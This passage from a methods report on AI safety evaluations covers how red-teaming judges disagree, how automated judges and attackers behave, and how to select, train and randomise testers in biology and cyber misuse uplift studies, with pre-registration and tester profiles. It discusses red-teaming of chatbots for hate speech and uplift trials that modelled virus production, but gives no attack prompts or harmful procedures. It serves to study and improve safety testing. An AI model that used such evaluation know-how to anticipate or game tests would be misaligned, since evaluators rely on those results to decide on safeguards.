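Other disagreements reflected who the judges were. Weidinger and colleagues normally assigned conversations about a demographic group to judges from that group, and conversations about medicine or public affairs to medical professionals or fact-checkers. To test whether demographic matching mattered, they also had people from outside the group judge some of the conversations. Judges from the group said the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases and outsiders in 41%, a statistically significant difference. For stereotypes,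 the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The combined figures are less clear. Insiders reported a broken rule in 45% of cases. For outsiders, the paper's text gives 30%, but its tables give 38% or 39%. A combined rate must lie between the rates for the two rules, which were both about 41% for outsiders, so the true gap is probably only about four to six points. Only 17% of the conversations were judged by both groups, so part of the gap may come from differences between the conversations.

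The written reasons nevertheless suggest that insiders noticed different things. They more often objected to indirect references to their group and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the chatbot did not challenge a user's offensive remark, and more willing to accept a disclaimer as a sign that it had behaved properly. If three of ten judges belong to the targeted group and only those three recognise an insult, a majority vote records no harm. Removing this kind of disagreement would discard the information that the organisers recruited those judges to provide.

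Weidinger and colleagues use an arbitrator when the two judges' ratings are at least two steps apart on the four-point scale. Like the judges, the arbitrator has to match the targeted group or have the relevant expertise. The arbitrator reads the conversation and both judges' reasons, then gives a rating and an explanation. The original judges do not change their ratings, and the researchers keep all three. RAND's judges, by contrast, discussed their scores and then revised them. Arbitrators usually agreed partly with each judge and often identified the word in the rule that had caused the disagreement.

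Arbitration does not cover the kind of disagreement that most affects the success rate. If one judge rates an attempt "probably broke the rule" and another rates it "probably didn't", it does not go to an arbitrator because the ratings are only one step apart, even though one counts as a success and the other as a failure. The researchers also did not measure whether arbitration made the verdicts more accurate or more repeatable. They justify it by their reading of the explanations, which shows that arbitrators took the work seriously but not that a second arbitrator would have reached the same conclusion.

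STAR's structured instructions have stronger support. They spread attacks evenly across demographic groups, except those for which recruitment fell short, and this let the researchers examine combinations of race and gender. A statistical model that included these combinations fitted the results better than one that treated race and gender separately (p = 0.004 for hate speech and 0.016 for stereotypes). Exploratory tests suggested that the chatbot was more likely to produce stereotypes about some groups of non-White women. An unstructured exercise with few attacks on those groups could easily have missed this. The researchers warn that specialists may find such instructions restrictive, and suggest presenting the instructions to them as starting points.

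Whether to remove a disagreement therefore depends on its cause, which evaluators can investigate. If judges converge after the organisers clarify a rule, the rule was probably unclear. If one judge rates the same output differently a week later, the difference is noise. If judges still disagree after clarification and their verdicts vary with their backgrounds, the evaluator should report each group's verdicts separately, so that the company knows who thought the output was harmful when it decides whether to release the model. On factual questions, such as whether a chatbot's technical instructions would work, an expert's judgement should count for more than a vote.

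### What automated judges fix

Large exercises produce more output than people can read. One practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues about a competition with more than two million interactions, and others said human judges were hard to recruit. Automated judges, usually language models with a written scoring guide, can handle this volume without getting tired, and they spare people from reading most of the disturbing material. In their 2026 experiment, Feffer and colleagues scored all 20,812 responses with one model and the same scoring guide, so differences between judges could not explain why one set of instructions did better than another.

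A model acting as a judge can give the same output different scores on different runs. One interviewee complained that a widely used automated judge did this, though he thought outright misclassifications were rare. Feffer and colleagues made their judge's verdicts more repeatable by setting its randomness to zero, but a judge with this setting can still make the same mistake every time.

Scoring more outputs does not remove a judge's systematic errors. Suppose an automated judge flags 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 20% of a model's outputs are harmful, the judge flags 22%, which is close. If the developer reduces the harmful share to 2%, the judge flags 6.7%, mostly false alarms, so a tenfold improvement appears to be only about threefold.

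People still decide what an automated judge looks for. In Feffer and colleagues' experiment, the judge scored each response out of ten, and the researchers counted scores of six or more as successes. A cut-off of eight would have lowered the success rate wherever the judge had given sixes and sevens. Several of the practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed used existing automated classifiers and so adopted those tools' definitions of harm. The interviewees were unsure whether some outputs counted as harmful, such as when a chatbot answers a dangerous question with invented instructions that would never work. Automating the judgement applies someone's answer to every output, whether or not anyone has thought it through.

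Automated attackers have a similar limitation. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, responds to studies in which automated red-teaming found more vulnerabilities than people did, at lower cost. He argues that these comparisons measure only how thoroughly an attacker searches a list of harms that developers fixed in advance. Any attacker who works from that list, human or automated, will miss harms that aren't on it. He reports that prompts in other languages revealed harms that English-language tests had missed, and he therefore recommends evaluators whose circumstances differ from the developers'.

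One interviewee wanted evaluators to test automated judges on the task in question before relying on them. Evaluators could have two people and the automated judge rate the same few hundred outputs. If kappa between the judge and each person is about as high as kappa between the two people, the judge can replace either person about as well as they can replace each other. If the two people were outsiders like those in STAR, a judge that closely matched them would pass this test, but it would also flag hate speech less often than the people targeted by that speech.

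## Selecting, training and assigning testers

Evaluators can deal with some of the differences between testers before a study starts by restricting who takes part, training everyone, or controlling how they divide people between the group with AI and the group without it. Restricting and training make individual testers more alike, while careful assignment makes only the two groups alike, which is often enough for a fair comparison.

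### Choosing who takes part

An eligibility rule is an easy way to remove the largest differences between testers. For example, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* limited participants to two weeks of laboratory experience, so no trained biologist could end up in one group by chance. The schedule also shaped the sample, because few people with full-time jobs could attend the required 39 four-hour weekday sessions in one summer. Of those who took part, 81% were undergraduates.

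*STREAM (ChemBio)* reports that, according to practitioners, organisations sometimes use only their own employees, or only people with a security clearance, as testers. These testers may know more about technology or biology than the attackers the study is about. Colleagues may also help one another, which spoils a study of what individuals can do alone.

A skill test selects testers more precisely than a rule about their background, but it takes time, turns willing recruits away and changes the result. For example, admitting only practised chatbot users would make the AI group more uniform, but it would also raise the measured uplift, and the study would not show how much AI helps beginners.

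A test also controls only for the skill it measures. In the laboratory trial's control group, nonverbal reasoning predicted success at growing cells but biology experience did not, perhaps because the eligibility rule had already removed most differences in experience. A stricter limit on experience would probably not have made those participants' results much more alike.

### Training without teaching the subject

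Practitioners interviewed for STREAM said that some participants do not realise they can show a chatbot a photograph of an experiment that has gone wrong. Others rely on the chatbot so much that they forget they can still search the web. A short training course can reduce both problems.

The control group may need training too, even though its members will not use AI. STREAM warns that a course for the AI group alone may "leak" knowledge of the subject. If the instructor demonstrates good prompts with biology questions, the participants also see the answers. Suppose that the course's examples raise anyone's chance of success on the invented task by 5 points. If only the AI group attends, an evaluator testing novices will compare 35% with 10% and report an uplift of 25 points instead of 20. Random assignment can't correct this, because everyone who gets the AI also gets the biology lesson.

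If both groups attend, the comparison is between 35% and 15%, and the uplift is again 20 points. The laboratory trial took this approach. Before assigning participants to groups, the researchers gave them all a four-hour course on writing prompts, using image and document tools, and coping with false answers. The exercises were loosely related to biology but did not come from the study's tasks. Because participants did not yet know their group, it could not affect how seriously they took the course, and anyone who quit during the course could not unbalance the groups.

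Training all the testers has drawbacks. The 76 people in the control group spent a combined 300 hours or so learning to use tools that the researchers then blocked. They may also have been more tempted to use a chatbot secretly, having just seen what one can do. Only four admitted to occasionally using AI for help with the study, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions, but others may have used it without admitting it.

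The four-hour course may also have been too short. It covered image tools, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and the trial's researchers suggest stronger and more frequent training in future. OpenAI gave its participants time to practise with the model and ask expert facilitators questions, whereas Mouton and colleagues gave each RAND team a two-page introduction to AI assistants.

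A course built around the study's own tasks would probably teach participants more about using AI for those tasks, but it would also teach them more biology. Giving the course to both groups keeps the comparison fair, but the AI can add less if the control group learns a lot of biology. A general course is therefore safer for a study of untrained novices. The extra biology matters less when participants already know the subject.

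### Spreading experts evenly

In stratified randomisation, the evaluator sorts participants by a trait such as expertise, then assigns them at random within each level. In a study of 20 novices and 20 experts where half the participants will use AI, the evaluator shuffles the experts' names and gives AI to the first ten, then does the same with the novices. This guarantees that the group with AI and the group without it each contain ten experts.

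Under simple random assignment, she shuffles all 40 names and gives the first 20 people access to AI. The experts split evenly between the two groups only about a quarter of the time, and there is about an 11% chance that one group gets at least 13 of them. The table shows the results she should expect if experts succeed 60% of the time without AI and 65% with it, and novices improve from 10% to 30%, as before.

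| Assignment | Experts with AI | Experts without AI | Success with AI | Success without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified | 10 | 10 | 47.5% | 35% | +12.5 points |
| Simple, 13 experts in the AI group | 13 | 7 | 52.75% | 27.5% | +25.25 points |
| Simple, 13 experts in the control group | 7 | 13 | 42.25% | 42.5% | −0.25 points |

The true average effect on these 40 people is 12.5 points. One unlucky draw doubles it and the opposite draw makes it disappear.

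Stratification prevents both accidents, but its usual benefit is modest. On this task it cuts the standard error from about 15.4 points to 13.9, as much as recruiting ten more people would. Most of the uncertainty comes from which individuals happen to succeed, and 40 people are still far too few to detect an effect of 12.5 points reliably. The analysis also has to compare experts with experts and novices with novices, because pooling everyone would give the larger standard error even though the groups were balanced.

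The evaluator must measure the trait before assigning anyone, and can stratify on only a few traits. Three traits with two levels each produce eight categories. With 40 participants, that leaves an average of five people per category, who can't be split evenly between two groups. It makes sense to stratify on the one or two traits most likely to affect the result and leave the rest to chance and later adjustment. Some practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested stratifying on previous experience with AI.

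OpenAI's trial in effect stratified participants by expertise, since it randomised biologists and students separately. The laboratory trial also used stratified randomisation, but it stratified by morning and afternoon session to make sure there were enough workstations. This balanced the groups by time of day but left participants' experience to chance. When a report describes a trial as "stratified", it therefore helps to check which trait the term refers to.

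Recruiters also must not control which group participants join, or they could steer promising ones into the AI group. In the laboratory trial, an independent statistician assigned participants using a public source of random numbers, and the study's staff could not see the list of assignments.

### Matching teams

When people work in teams, evaluators can give every team the same mix of skills, such as the strategist, biologist and AI user that RAND suggested. Some biologists will still be better than others, so evaluators should also draw each team's members at random from separate pools of strategists, biologists and AI users. Otherwise the best people may choose to work together.

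Fixed teams require more testers, because three people produce only one result. The mix of skills on a team also affects which real groups the result applies to. In a RAND team without a language model, the member experienced with language models had little opportunity to use that experience. A real group without AI would probably have recruited someone more useful, so the study's control teams may have been weaker than they needed to be. If so, the study overstated how much a model helps.

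### Using each person twice

Evaluators can avoid matching people altogether by having each person work both with and without AI, so that differences in ability largely cancel out. If *r* is the correlation between people's scores with and without AI, and scores are equally spread out in both conditions, this design needs

(1 − r) / 2

times as many people as a design with two separate groups. With a correlation of 0.5, ten people provide as much precision as 40 would in separate groups. Part of the saving comes simply from collecting two results from each person.

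Ten novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, so they could predict when they would next have AI and might have saved their effort for those tasks. METR's developer trial avoided a fixed order by randomly assigning each task to be done with or without AI.

The main weakness of this design is that participants remember what they learn from the AI. If AI raises scores by 20 points and a quarter of that gain persists without it, participants who start with AI will score 5 points too high in their later session without it. When half the participants start with AI, the average score without AI rises by 2.5 points, and the evaluator reports an uplift of 17.5 points instead of 20. Having half the participants start in each condition balances out ordinary practice and fatigue, but it does not remove this error,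 because only those who start with AI can carry its lessons into their other session.

The ten novices answered different questions in each condition, so they could not reuse answers, although they could reuse general knowledge of virology. This design suits laboratory work less well, because someone who has spent weeks learning to grow cells with a chatbot's help is no longer a novice for the second half of the study.

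### What variety costs

All of these methods are harder to use when testers are more varied. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no experience of biological laboratory work attempted the three-day task of getting bacteria to produce a harmless protein. The researchers randomly assigned five of them to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five to use only the internet.

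On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed all three days, and one of the five without it did. If ChatGPT had made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about half the time. After a second attempt, the totals rose to four with ChatGPT and three without it. A laboratory test confirmed the protein for three people with ChatGPT and two without it. Specialists helped participants who got stuck, which let more people attempt the later steps but made the final totals a poor measure of what participants could do alone.

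Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that a varied group of participants is desirable because it shows how different people use AI. But they say that learning enough from such a group would take a much larger sample, which may not be feasible. They also think that people's aptitude, temperament and motivation vary too much for formal significance tests to make sense in uplift studies. They recommend observing each participant in detail instead, for example by recording the number and type of mistakes at every step.

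Their point about sample size is right for some questions but not all. Suppose judges score a task in points. Among people with similar expertise, scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and experts average 3 points more than novices. The table gives the approximate total number of people an evaluator needs for an 80% chance of detecting an AI effect of half a point.

| What the evaluator does | People needed |
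|---|---|
| Tests only novices or only experts | 125 |
| Tests equal numbers of both and ignores expertise | 410 |
| Tests equal numbers of both, stratifies, and compares like with like | 125 |
| Measures the effect on each kind of tester separately | 250 |
| Tests whether the two effects differ by half a point | 500 |

An evaluator who ignores the differences between testers needs more than three times as many of them as she would if they were all alike. If she plans for those differences, she can estimate the average effect on a mixed group with no more testers than she would need for a uniform one. Learning how different testers respond, which is what Romero-Severson and colleagues most want to know, requires a far larger study. Keeping the sample small also depends on recording the trait that matters. Evaluators can sort testers by expertise fairly easily, but temperament is harder to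 measure, and any unmeasured variation stays in the results as noise.

### Does standardising make findings brittle?

Mouton and colleagues raise a different objection. They accept that tests should be repeatable, but argue that focusing too much on standard methods produces "brittle solutions", defences that work against a short list of expected threats and fail against others. Past attackers have been inventive, and real threats have often differed from those experts predicted, so a study that gave identical teams identical instructions might miss the approach a real attacker would take. Mouton and colleagues want diverse red-teamers and a growing range of scenarios.

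Yet the same report suggests that future studies use more teams with better standardised skills. RAND's handling of its scenarios shows how an evaluator can follow both recommendations, by keeping the variety but spreading it evenly between the groups being compared. The four scenarios differed in difficulty. Plans for the first averaged 2.7 points and plans for the second averaged 4.2, a much bigger gap than the 0.2 points between teams with and without a language model. The differences in difficulty favoured neither group, because every scenario had the same split of teams with and without a model.

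They did not do the same with the three extra teams, all of which worked with a language model. The diversity of real attackers is a good reason to recruit different kinds of people, but it doesn't justify distributing them unevenly between the groups.

This reply is less convincing about improvisation, since nobody can plan or measure an idea that no one has had yet. But evaluators can standardise the goal, time and resources, and leave the method open. In the laboratory trial, for example, participants had no protocols, chose from an inventory that included irrelevant materials, and could try as often as they liked. However, STREAM notes that a laboratory may be unable to supply the equipment for more than one method, and judges may find it hard to score very different approaches on one scale.

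### An average effect or a worst case

How similar testers should be depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends testing systems under both intended use and deliberate misuse, and notes that the two require quite different methods and expertise.

To estimate an average effect, an evaluator should recruit people who resemble the users in question, give them no more training than such users would have, and stratify on the traits that matter most. Excluding unusual people makes the estimate more precise, but if those people are part of the user population, the estimate no longer represents that whole population. Paskov and colleagues report that researchers sometimes choose a narrower sample anyway, because its results vary less or its members are less likely to drop out.

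To find the worst case, evaluators should choose skilled people with different backgrounds, train them thoroughly and give them plenty of time. If test scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 testers will on average score about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. Doubling the spread of scores therefore doubles the best tester's expected lead over the mean, although it makes the mean harder to estimate. Most of STREAM's interviewees thought that participants in tests of a model's maximum capability should either receive AI training or already know the tools. STREAM also recommends paying bonuses for reaching milestones, since real attackers may be highly motivated, but it warns that bonuses can tempt people to break the rules.

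An average can hide the most important result in such a search. If one person in 20 can do something dangerous with an AI model and nobody can do it without one, a trial with 20 people in each group has a 64% chance of seeing at least one success in the AI group. But the difference would need to be five successes against none to be statistically significant, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would report no significant uplift after a single success.

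An evaluator searching for the worst case would find out what the successful person did. The top scorer in any group has usually had some luck, so the evaluator could ask that person to attempt a similar task. She could then teach the method to new participants and randomly assign them to work with or without AI. Random assignment would test whether the AI helped, since someone who has AI may succeed for other reasons. RAND's highest-scoring team, for example, had AI but relied mainly on published papers.

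As a rule of thumb for worst-case studies, Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest giving the AI to at least 100 people if a determined attacker has only a 1% chance of giving up after each failure. The aim is to detect a success that happens about once in 100 attempts. But a study of 100 people still has a 37% chance of missing such a success, and reducing that chance to 5% would take about 300 people. Giving each person one attempt also leaves out what an attacker would learn from repeated failures. A few skilled testers with months to work may therefore represent that attacker better than hundreds of novices with an afternoon each.

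## Registering the protocol and analysis in advance

An evaluator who has balanced her groups of testers still has to decide who counts as an expert, whose results to leave out and which statistical test to run. If she decides after seeing the results, she may unintentionally favour the choices that give the clearest answer. Researchers guard against this with pre-registration, which means depositing a time-stamped plan before they see the data, or at least before they know which participants were in which group.

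For the invented task, the plan might admit anyone with up to ten years of laboratory experience, and define a novice as someone who reports less than one year on a form completed before random assignment. It would name one main outcome, such as finishing the task within a day, and specify how to count people who drop out. It would also list the subgroups the evaluator will compare and the statistical model she will use. The choice of model can affect the result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites a project in which researchers reanalysed data from published studies in the social and behavioural sciences. They reached the original conclusion in 74% of the reanalyses, but closely matched the original estimate in only 34%.

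The timing of registration also matters. The first question in *Preregistration Template from AsPredicted.org*, a form researchers can complete on the public archive OSF, is whether they have already collected any data, with a note that "yes" is a discouraged answer.

### Moving the line between novice and expert

Suppose 160 testers attempt a task, half of them with AI. Overall, 52.5% succeed with AI and 42.5% without it, a difference that chance could easily produce (P = 0.20). The analyst then sorts the testers by experience.

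| Laboratory experience | Successes with AI | Successes without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 of 20 | 7 of 20 | +20 points |
| Under one year | 14 of 20 | 7 of 20 | +35 points |
| One to three years | 8 of 20 | 10 of 20 | −10 points |
| Over three years | 9 of 20 | 10 of 20 | −5 points |

If AI raised everyone's chance of success by the same amount, random variation would still produce differences at least this large among the four rows more than 10% of the time. But the analyst has not specified the cutoff between novices and experts, and she has three to choose from.

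| Who counts as a novice | Effect on novices | Effect on experts | Gap between the effects | P value for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | +20 points | +7 points | 13 points | 0.46 |
| Under one year | +27.5 points | −7.5 points | 35 points | 0.02 |
| Up to three years | +15 points | −5 points | 20 points | 0.27 |

With the line at one year, she can report that AI helps novices a great deal and slightly hinders experts. The P value of 0.02 would be fair if she had chosen that line beforehand, but it is misleading if she tried all three and kept the best. She can also try other traits. If she tests four unrelated ones at the usual 5% level, she has about a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of finding at least one "significant" subgroup difference, even if none of them changes the AI's effect.

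According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, this is probably the main reason so many published studies find subgroup effects. Its example is a researcher who is disappointed with the overall result, splits the participants by their fathers' age and gets a P value of 0.048.

A registered plan can include more than one cut-off. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two experiments on whether an AI tool can make distant policy risks feel closer. The researchers registered two cut-offs for participants' familiarity, at scores of 2 and 3. Readers therefore know to expect both results and can tell if a third cut-off is added later. Although these experiments were not safety evaluations, evaluators could register several cut-offs for testers' expertise in the same way.

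### A registered trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports an eight-week laboratory trial that found no significant effect on its main outcome. The researchers registered the trial before participants began any activities. They registered the detailed statistical analysis plan separately, after the trial had started but before unblinding, when they learned who had been given AI. The first registration also fixed the times at which an independent statistician would take numbers from a public random source, so nobody could redraw the groups until they got a favourable split.

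When they finished the analysis plan, the researchers could know that few participants were completing the core tasks, but not which group was doing better. The plan therefore replaced the z-test specified in the first registration, which is unreliable when successes are rare, with Fisher's exact test. The choice made no difference for the main outcome. For the cell task, Fisher's test gave P = 0.059, whereas a simple z-test on the published success rates gives about 0.04. The change therefore moved the trial's most promising result from just inside the usual 0.05 threshold to just outside it. Readers would have had good reason to be suspicious if the researchers had switched tests in the other direction after unblinding.

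The plan's rule about exclusions was just as important. It required the main analysis to include all 153 participants, even those who dropped out, and made the analysis of the 128 who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions a supporting one. Among those 128, 79.7% of people with AI succeeded at the cell task, compared with 62.5% of people without it (P = 0.025). Without a plan, an analyst could have treated the 128 as the main sample and reported a significant effect.

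A change that is harder to assess came after the trial ended but before unblinding, when the researchers lowered the success threshold for one core task to a fifth of its original value because participants had received too little material to reach it. They could not have known which group this would favour. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* nevertheless advises reporting the results under both versions when a measure has to be changed.

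### What its subgroup tests can show

The analysis plan also specified tests of whether participants' traits changed the AI's effect. The researchers ran these tests only on the cell task because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. They found no statistically significant evidence that the effect depended on biology experience (P = 0.27) or self-reported experience with language models (P = 0.12).

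The estimates are too uncertain to show that expertise doesn't matter. AI multiplied the odds of success in the cell task by about 1.8, and each additional standard deviation of biology experience multiplied that figure by an estimated 0.68. If that estimate is right, AI multiplied the odds by about 2.6 for people with almost no experience, but by only 1.2 for people who scored around 9 on the 30-point questionnaire. However, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.68 runs from 0.34 to 1.36, so the data also fit a much steeper decline, no change, or a larger benefit for more experienced people.

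For experience with AI, the estimate was 0.57, with an interval from 0.28 to 1.16. If anything, this suggests that people who had used language models less gained more, the opposite of what one might expect, but it could easily be chance. The four-hour course that everyone took may also have helped beginners catch up.

The trial had little chance of settling whether the benefit of AI depends on biology experience, because it admitted only novices, 84% of whom scored 10 or less on the questionnaire. MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a statistics page from a British research unit, notes that selecting people by a trait narrows the trait's range and makes it harder to detect whether an effect depends on it. If the spread of experience is halved, researchers need four times as many people to detect the same dependence. A trial of novices also can't show that a professional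 virologist would gain as much from AI as an undergraduate.

Another weakness is that, according to the trial's published diagram, the researchers collected the baseline surveys in the fifth session, after participants had already begun working with or without AI. Measuring this late can bias a subgroup test even if the test was registered in advance.

The trial's results for nonverbal reasoning also illustrate an error that Data Colada describes. An increase of one standard deviation in reasoning ability multiplied the odds of success by almost the same amount in both groups (1.95 in the control group and 1.84 in the AI group), and a direct test found no significant difference between the two estimates (P = 0.90). But because reasoning scores significantly predicted success only in the control group (P = 0.020, compared with 0.075 in the AI group), a careless analyst might conclude that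 AI makes reasoning ability less important.

To show that expertise makes little difference, researchers would have to state beforehand how large a difference would matter, then collect enough data to rule out one that large. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests considering this approach, called equivalence testing, when researchers expect a small effect or none.

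### Why subgroup effects need so many people

Statisticians call a difference in effect between two subgroups an interaction. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, explains why interactions are hard to detect.

Suppose that N people take part, half of them with AI, and that scores within each group have a standard deviation of σ. The AI's average effect is the difference between two averages of N/2 people each. Its standard error is

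√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

Now suppose that half the participants are novices and half are experts, and that half of each kind use AI. The interaction is the effect on novices minus the effect on experts, so it combines four averages of only N/4 people each. Its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N,

which is twice as large. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample, researchers need four times as many people to estimate the interaction as precisely as the average effect. If the interaction is also only half as large as the average effect, they need another factor of four, which makes 16.

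| Effect on novices | Effect on experts | Average effect | Interaction | Sample needed, relative to the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 15 points | 20 points | 10 points | 16 times |
| 30 points | 10 points | 20 points | 20 points | 4 times |
| 40 points | 0 points | 20 points | 40 points | The same |

The factor of 16 therefore depends on a guess about how much the effects differ. The post treats the first row as a reasonable default, since an effect usually varies somewhat without vanishing. AI assistance could be an exception if it supplies knowledge that experts have and novices lack. In the invented task, novices gain 20 points and experts 5, so the interaction (15 points) is larger than the average effect (12.5 points). With equal numbers of novices and experts, an evaluator would need about 385 people for an 80% chance of detecting the average effect, and about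 1,070 for the same chance of detecting the interaction.

Unequal subgroups increase the required sample size further. If only one tester in ten is an expert, which is likely when experts are expensive, the evaluator needs 2.8 times as many testers as she would with equal numbers of experts and non-experts.

A study that ignores this arithmetic is likely to miss real differences and to exaggerate the ones it finds. If it has an 80% chance of detecting its average effect, it has only about a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. When it does detect one, the estimate is on average more than three times too large. Gelman's post therefore recommends that researchers look at interactions but accept the uncertainty instead of searching for significant ones.

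The laboratory trial's designers wanted about 150 participants to detect a 22-point effect on the main outcome. Detecting an 11-point difference in that effect between two equal-sized groups of novices would have taken around 2,400 people, each spending eight weeks in a laboratory.

### What the guidelines ask for

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers register their protocol and analysis plan, publish every version, and explain any departures from them. Its 33 guidelines also call for specifying subgroups beforehand, including groups defined by baseline skill and AI literacy, and testing directly for an interaction when comparing them. It says such tests need about four times the sample, which is right when the interaction is as large as the average effect but too low when it is smaller.

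The guidelines also recommend a stricter significance threshold for new causal claims about AI, P < 0.005 instead of 0.05, because early studies in a young field can set precedents. Direct replications and very large registered studies may use a looser threshold. The 35-point gap in the example above has a P value of 0.02, so it would not meet the 0.005 threshold.

Lowering the threshold to 0.005 requires about 70% more participants for the same chance of detecting an effect. The guidelines suggest planning for effects of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when there is no better estimate. At the stricter threshold, a two-group study would need roughly 330 to 590 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, at least twice as many as the laboratory trial had.

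A stricter threshold protects against false claims that AI has an effect, but it also makes missing a real effect more likely unless the sample grows. In a study of dangerous capabilities, missing a real effect may be the worse mistake. A developer deciding on safeguards should probably not ignore an uplift estimate just because its P value is 0.02. The guidelines allow for this by recommending that researchers report exact P values and confidence intervals and grade the strength of the evidence.

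They also tie the strength of a claim to how far others can check it, using four levels of transparency:

- **Disclosure:** researchers say whether they registered the study, shared the data and so on.
- **Sharing:** they deposit the plans, data and code where others can use them.
- **Verification:** an independent party confirms that the materials are complete, that the code produces the reported results, and that the registration came before data collection.
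- **Repeatability:** others rerun the analysis, try different reasonable analyses, or repeat the study with new participants.

The laboratory trial's analysis plan came after data collection had begun, but blinding kept the researchers from seeing the comparison they were planning to make. It therefore seems too harsh to count the timing against the plan, as a literal reading of the third level would.

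The framework's developers acknowledge that it has not yet been validated, including through systematic community review and pilot use. They expect some teams to struggle with its demands, but are wary of partial adoption because registration offers little protection if researchers don't disclose all their outcomes.

### How far registration reaches

Nobody appears to have published a count of the uplift studies or red-teaming exercises that researchers register. *STREAM (ChemBio)* says that AI evaluation has no design and reporting standards of its own for uplift studies, and directs researchers to those of other fields, including SPIRIT for trial protocols and CONSORT for reporting results, both from medicine. Borrowing from medicine is feasible, since the laboratory trial followed CONSORT.

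Red-teaming is harder to register, because organisers hire testers for their inventiveness, which a fixed list of attacks would rule out. An organiser could still register how many attempts each tester will make, when testers must stop, and how she will combine the judges' verdicts. In the earlier example of two judges, changing only how the verdicts were combined moved the success rate from 20% to 40%.

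Registration constrains the analysts but doesn't make the testers any more alike. The two institutes that reported uplifts of 17 and 8 points would have got results just as far apart if they had registered every detail. Readers could at least have learned from the registrations whom each institute planned to recruit, but not who actually took part.

### Registering sensitive studies

A public plan for a study of biological or cyber misuse could reveal which tasks the evaluators consider dangerous. But evaluators can register a plan without publishing it immediately. For example, a change log in the AEA RCT Registry, the American Economic Association's registry for randomised trials, shows that one plan was private in October 2025 and public by January 2026, after the trial was complete.

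Some plans may have to stay secret for longer. According to another log in the AEA RCT Registry, researchers replaced one analysis plan with another in 2025. The log lists a digital fingerprint for each file, which is a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file and that changes if even one letter of the file does. An AI developer could publish only its plan's fingerprint and later show the plan to a government auditor, who would recalculate the fingerprint to confirm that the plan had not changed.

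The log uses MD5 and SHA-1, two older methods for which specialists can now construct two different files with the same fingerprint, so a developer should use a newer method such as SHA-256. The developer would also have to register each study only once, or disclose every version. Otherwise it could deposit fingerprints for ten different plans and reveal whichever one suited the results.

Evaluators can publish much of a sensitive study's plan. The wording of the tasks may be dangerous to publish, but the definition of a novice, the number of participants, the exclusion rule and the choice of statistical test rarely are. The laboratory trial's registration and analysis plan are public, although its tasks modelled the production of a virus.

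## Recording who the testers were

A tester profile is a structured record of the people who took part in an evaluation. It covers their relevant background, measured skill, training, instructions and incentives. Evaluators can write one for participants, red-teamers, judges or the people who supply a human baseline.

Most of a tester profile is easy to fill in because the evaluator already knows what she paid the testers and what she told them. Skill is harder to record, so she may be tempted to list job titles or years of experience instead, which she can collect with a single question.

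### Why titles and years are weak substitutes

A person's job title depends on how their employer assigns titles as well as on their skill. For example, a "principal virologist" may have spent the past ten years managing budgets. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that the word "expert" leaves much room for interpretation and can cover people whose expertise has little to do with the threat in question.

Reputation is not a much better guide to how well someone will perform. In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman and colleagues asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would answer sets of questions. The experts largely agreed on who would do well, but their rankings were poor predictors of actual performance.

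Years of experience probably correlate with skill, but if the correlation is weak, choosing testers with equal experience does little to make them equally skilled. If the correlation is 0.3, the standard deviation of skill among people with the same number of years is still √(1 − 0.3²), or about 95%, of that in the whole group. A practical test that correlates with skill at 0.8 would work much better, because the standard deviation among people with equal scores would be only 60% of that in the whole group.

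A test of subject expertise could be a few short problems that resemble the study's task without revealing any of it. A test of skill in using AI could have everyone work with the same chatbot on a problem from a subject that none of them knows, so that subject knowledge doesn't help. Testers should take both tests before random assignment.

Testers' titles still belong in the profile. An average of 6.6 out of 12 on a home-made test means little to an outsider, but most can at least picture a third-year computing student. Publishing a sample question with the scores would make them easier to interpret, as would using the same test in several studies.

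### A profile of forty testers

In a hypothetical study, an evaluator asks 40 people to each repair ten security flaws planted in a practice web application. She randomly gives half the participants an AI model. Her profile of the group might look like this.

| | With AI (20 people) | Without AI (20 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 12 in computing, 8 in other fields | 12 in computing, 8 in other fields |
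| Years of programming work | Median 3, middle half 1 to 5 | Median 3, middle half 1 to 6 |
| Repair test before assignment (0 to 12) | Mean 6.6, standard deviation 2.4 | Mean 5.2, standard deviation 2.5 |
| Practical AI test before assignment (0 to 10) | Mean 5.4, standard deviation 2.1 | Mean 5.6, standard deviation 2.0 |
| Training | Two-hour general course in using AI | Same course |
| Instructions | Two-page brief and a short comprehension check | Same brief and check |
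| Pay | £25 an hour, plus £10 for each repair | Same pay |
| Time | 6 hours allowed, median 4.5 used | 6 hours allowed, median 5.5 used |
| Stayed to the end | 19 | 17 |

A separate entry would cover the judges, who were three security professionals from outside the company that made the AI and did not know which participants had used it. Two of them scored each repair, and agreement between scorers was 0.74 (kappa).

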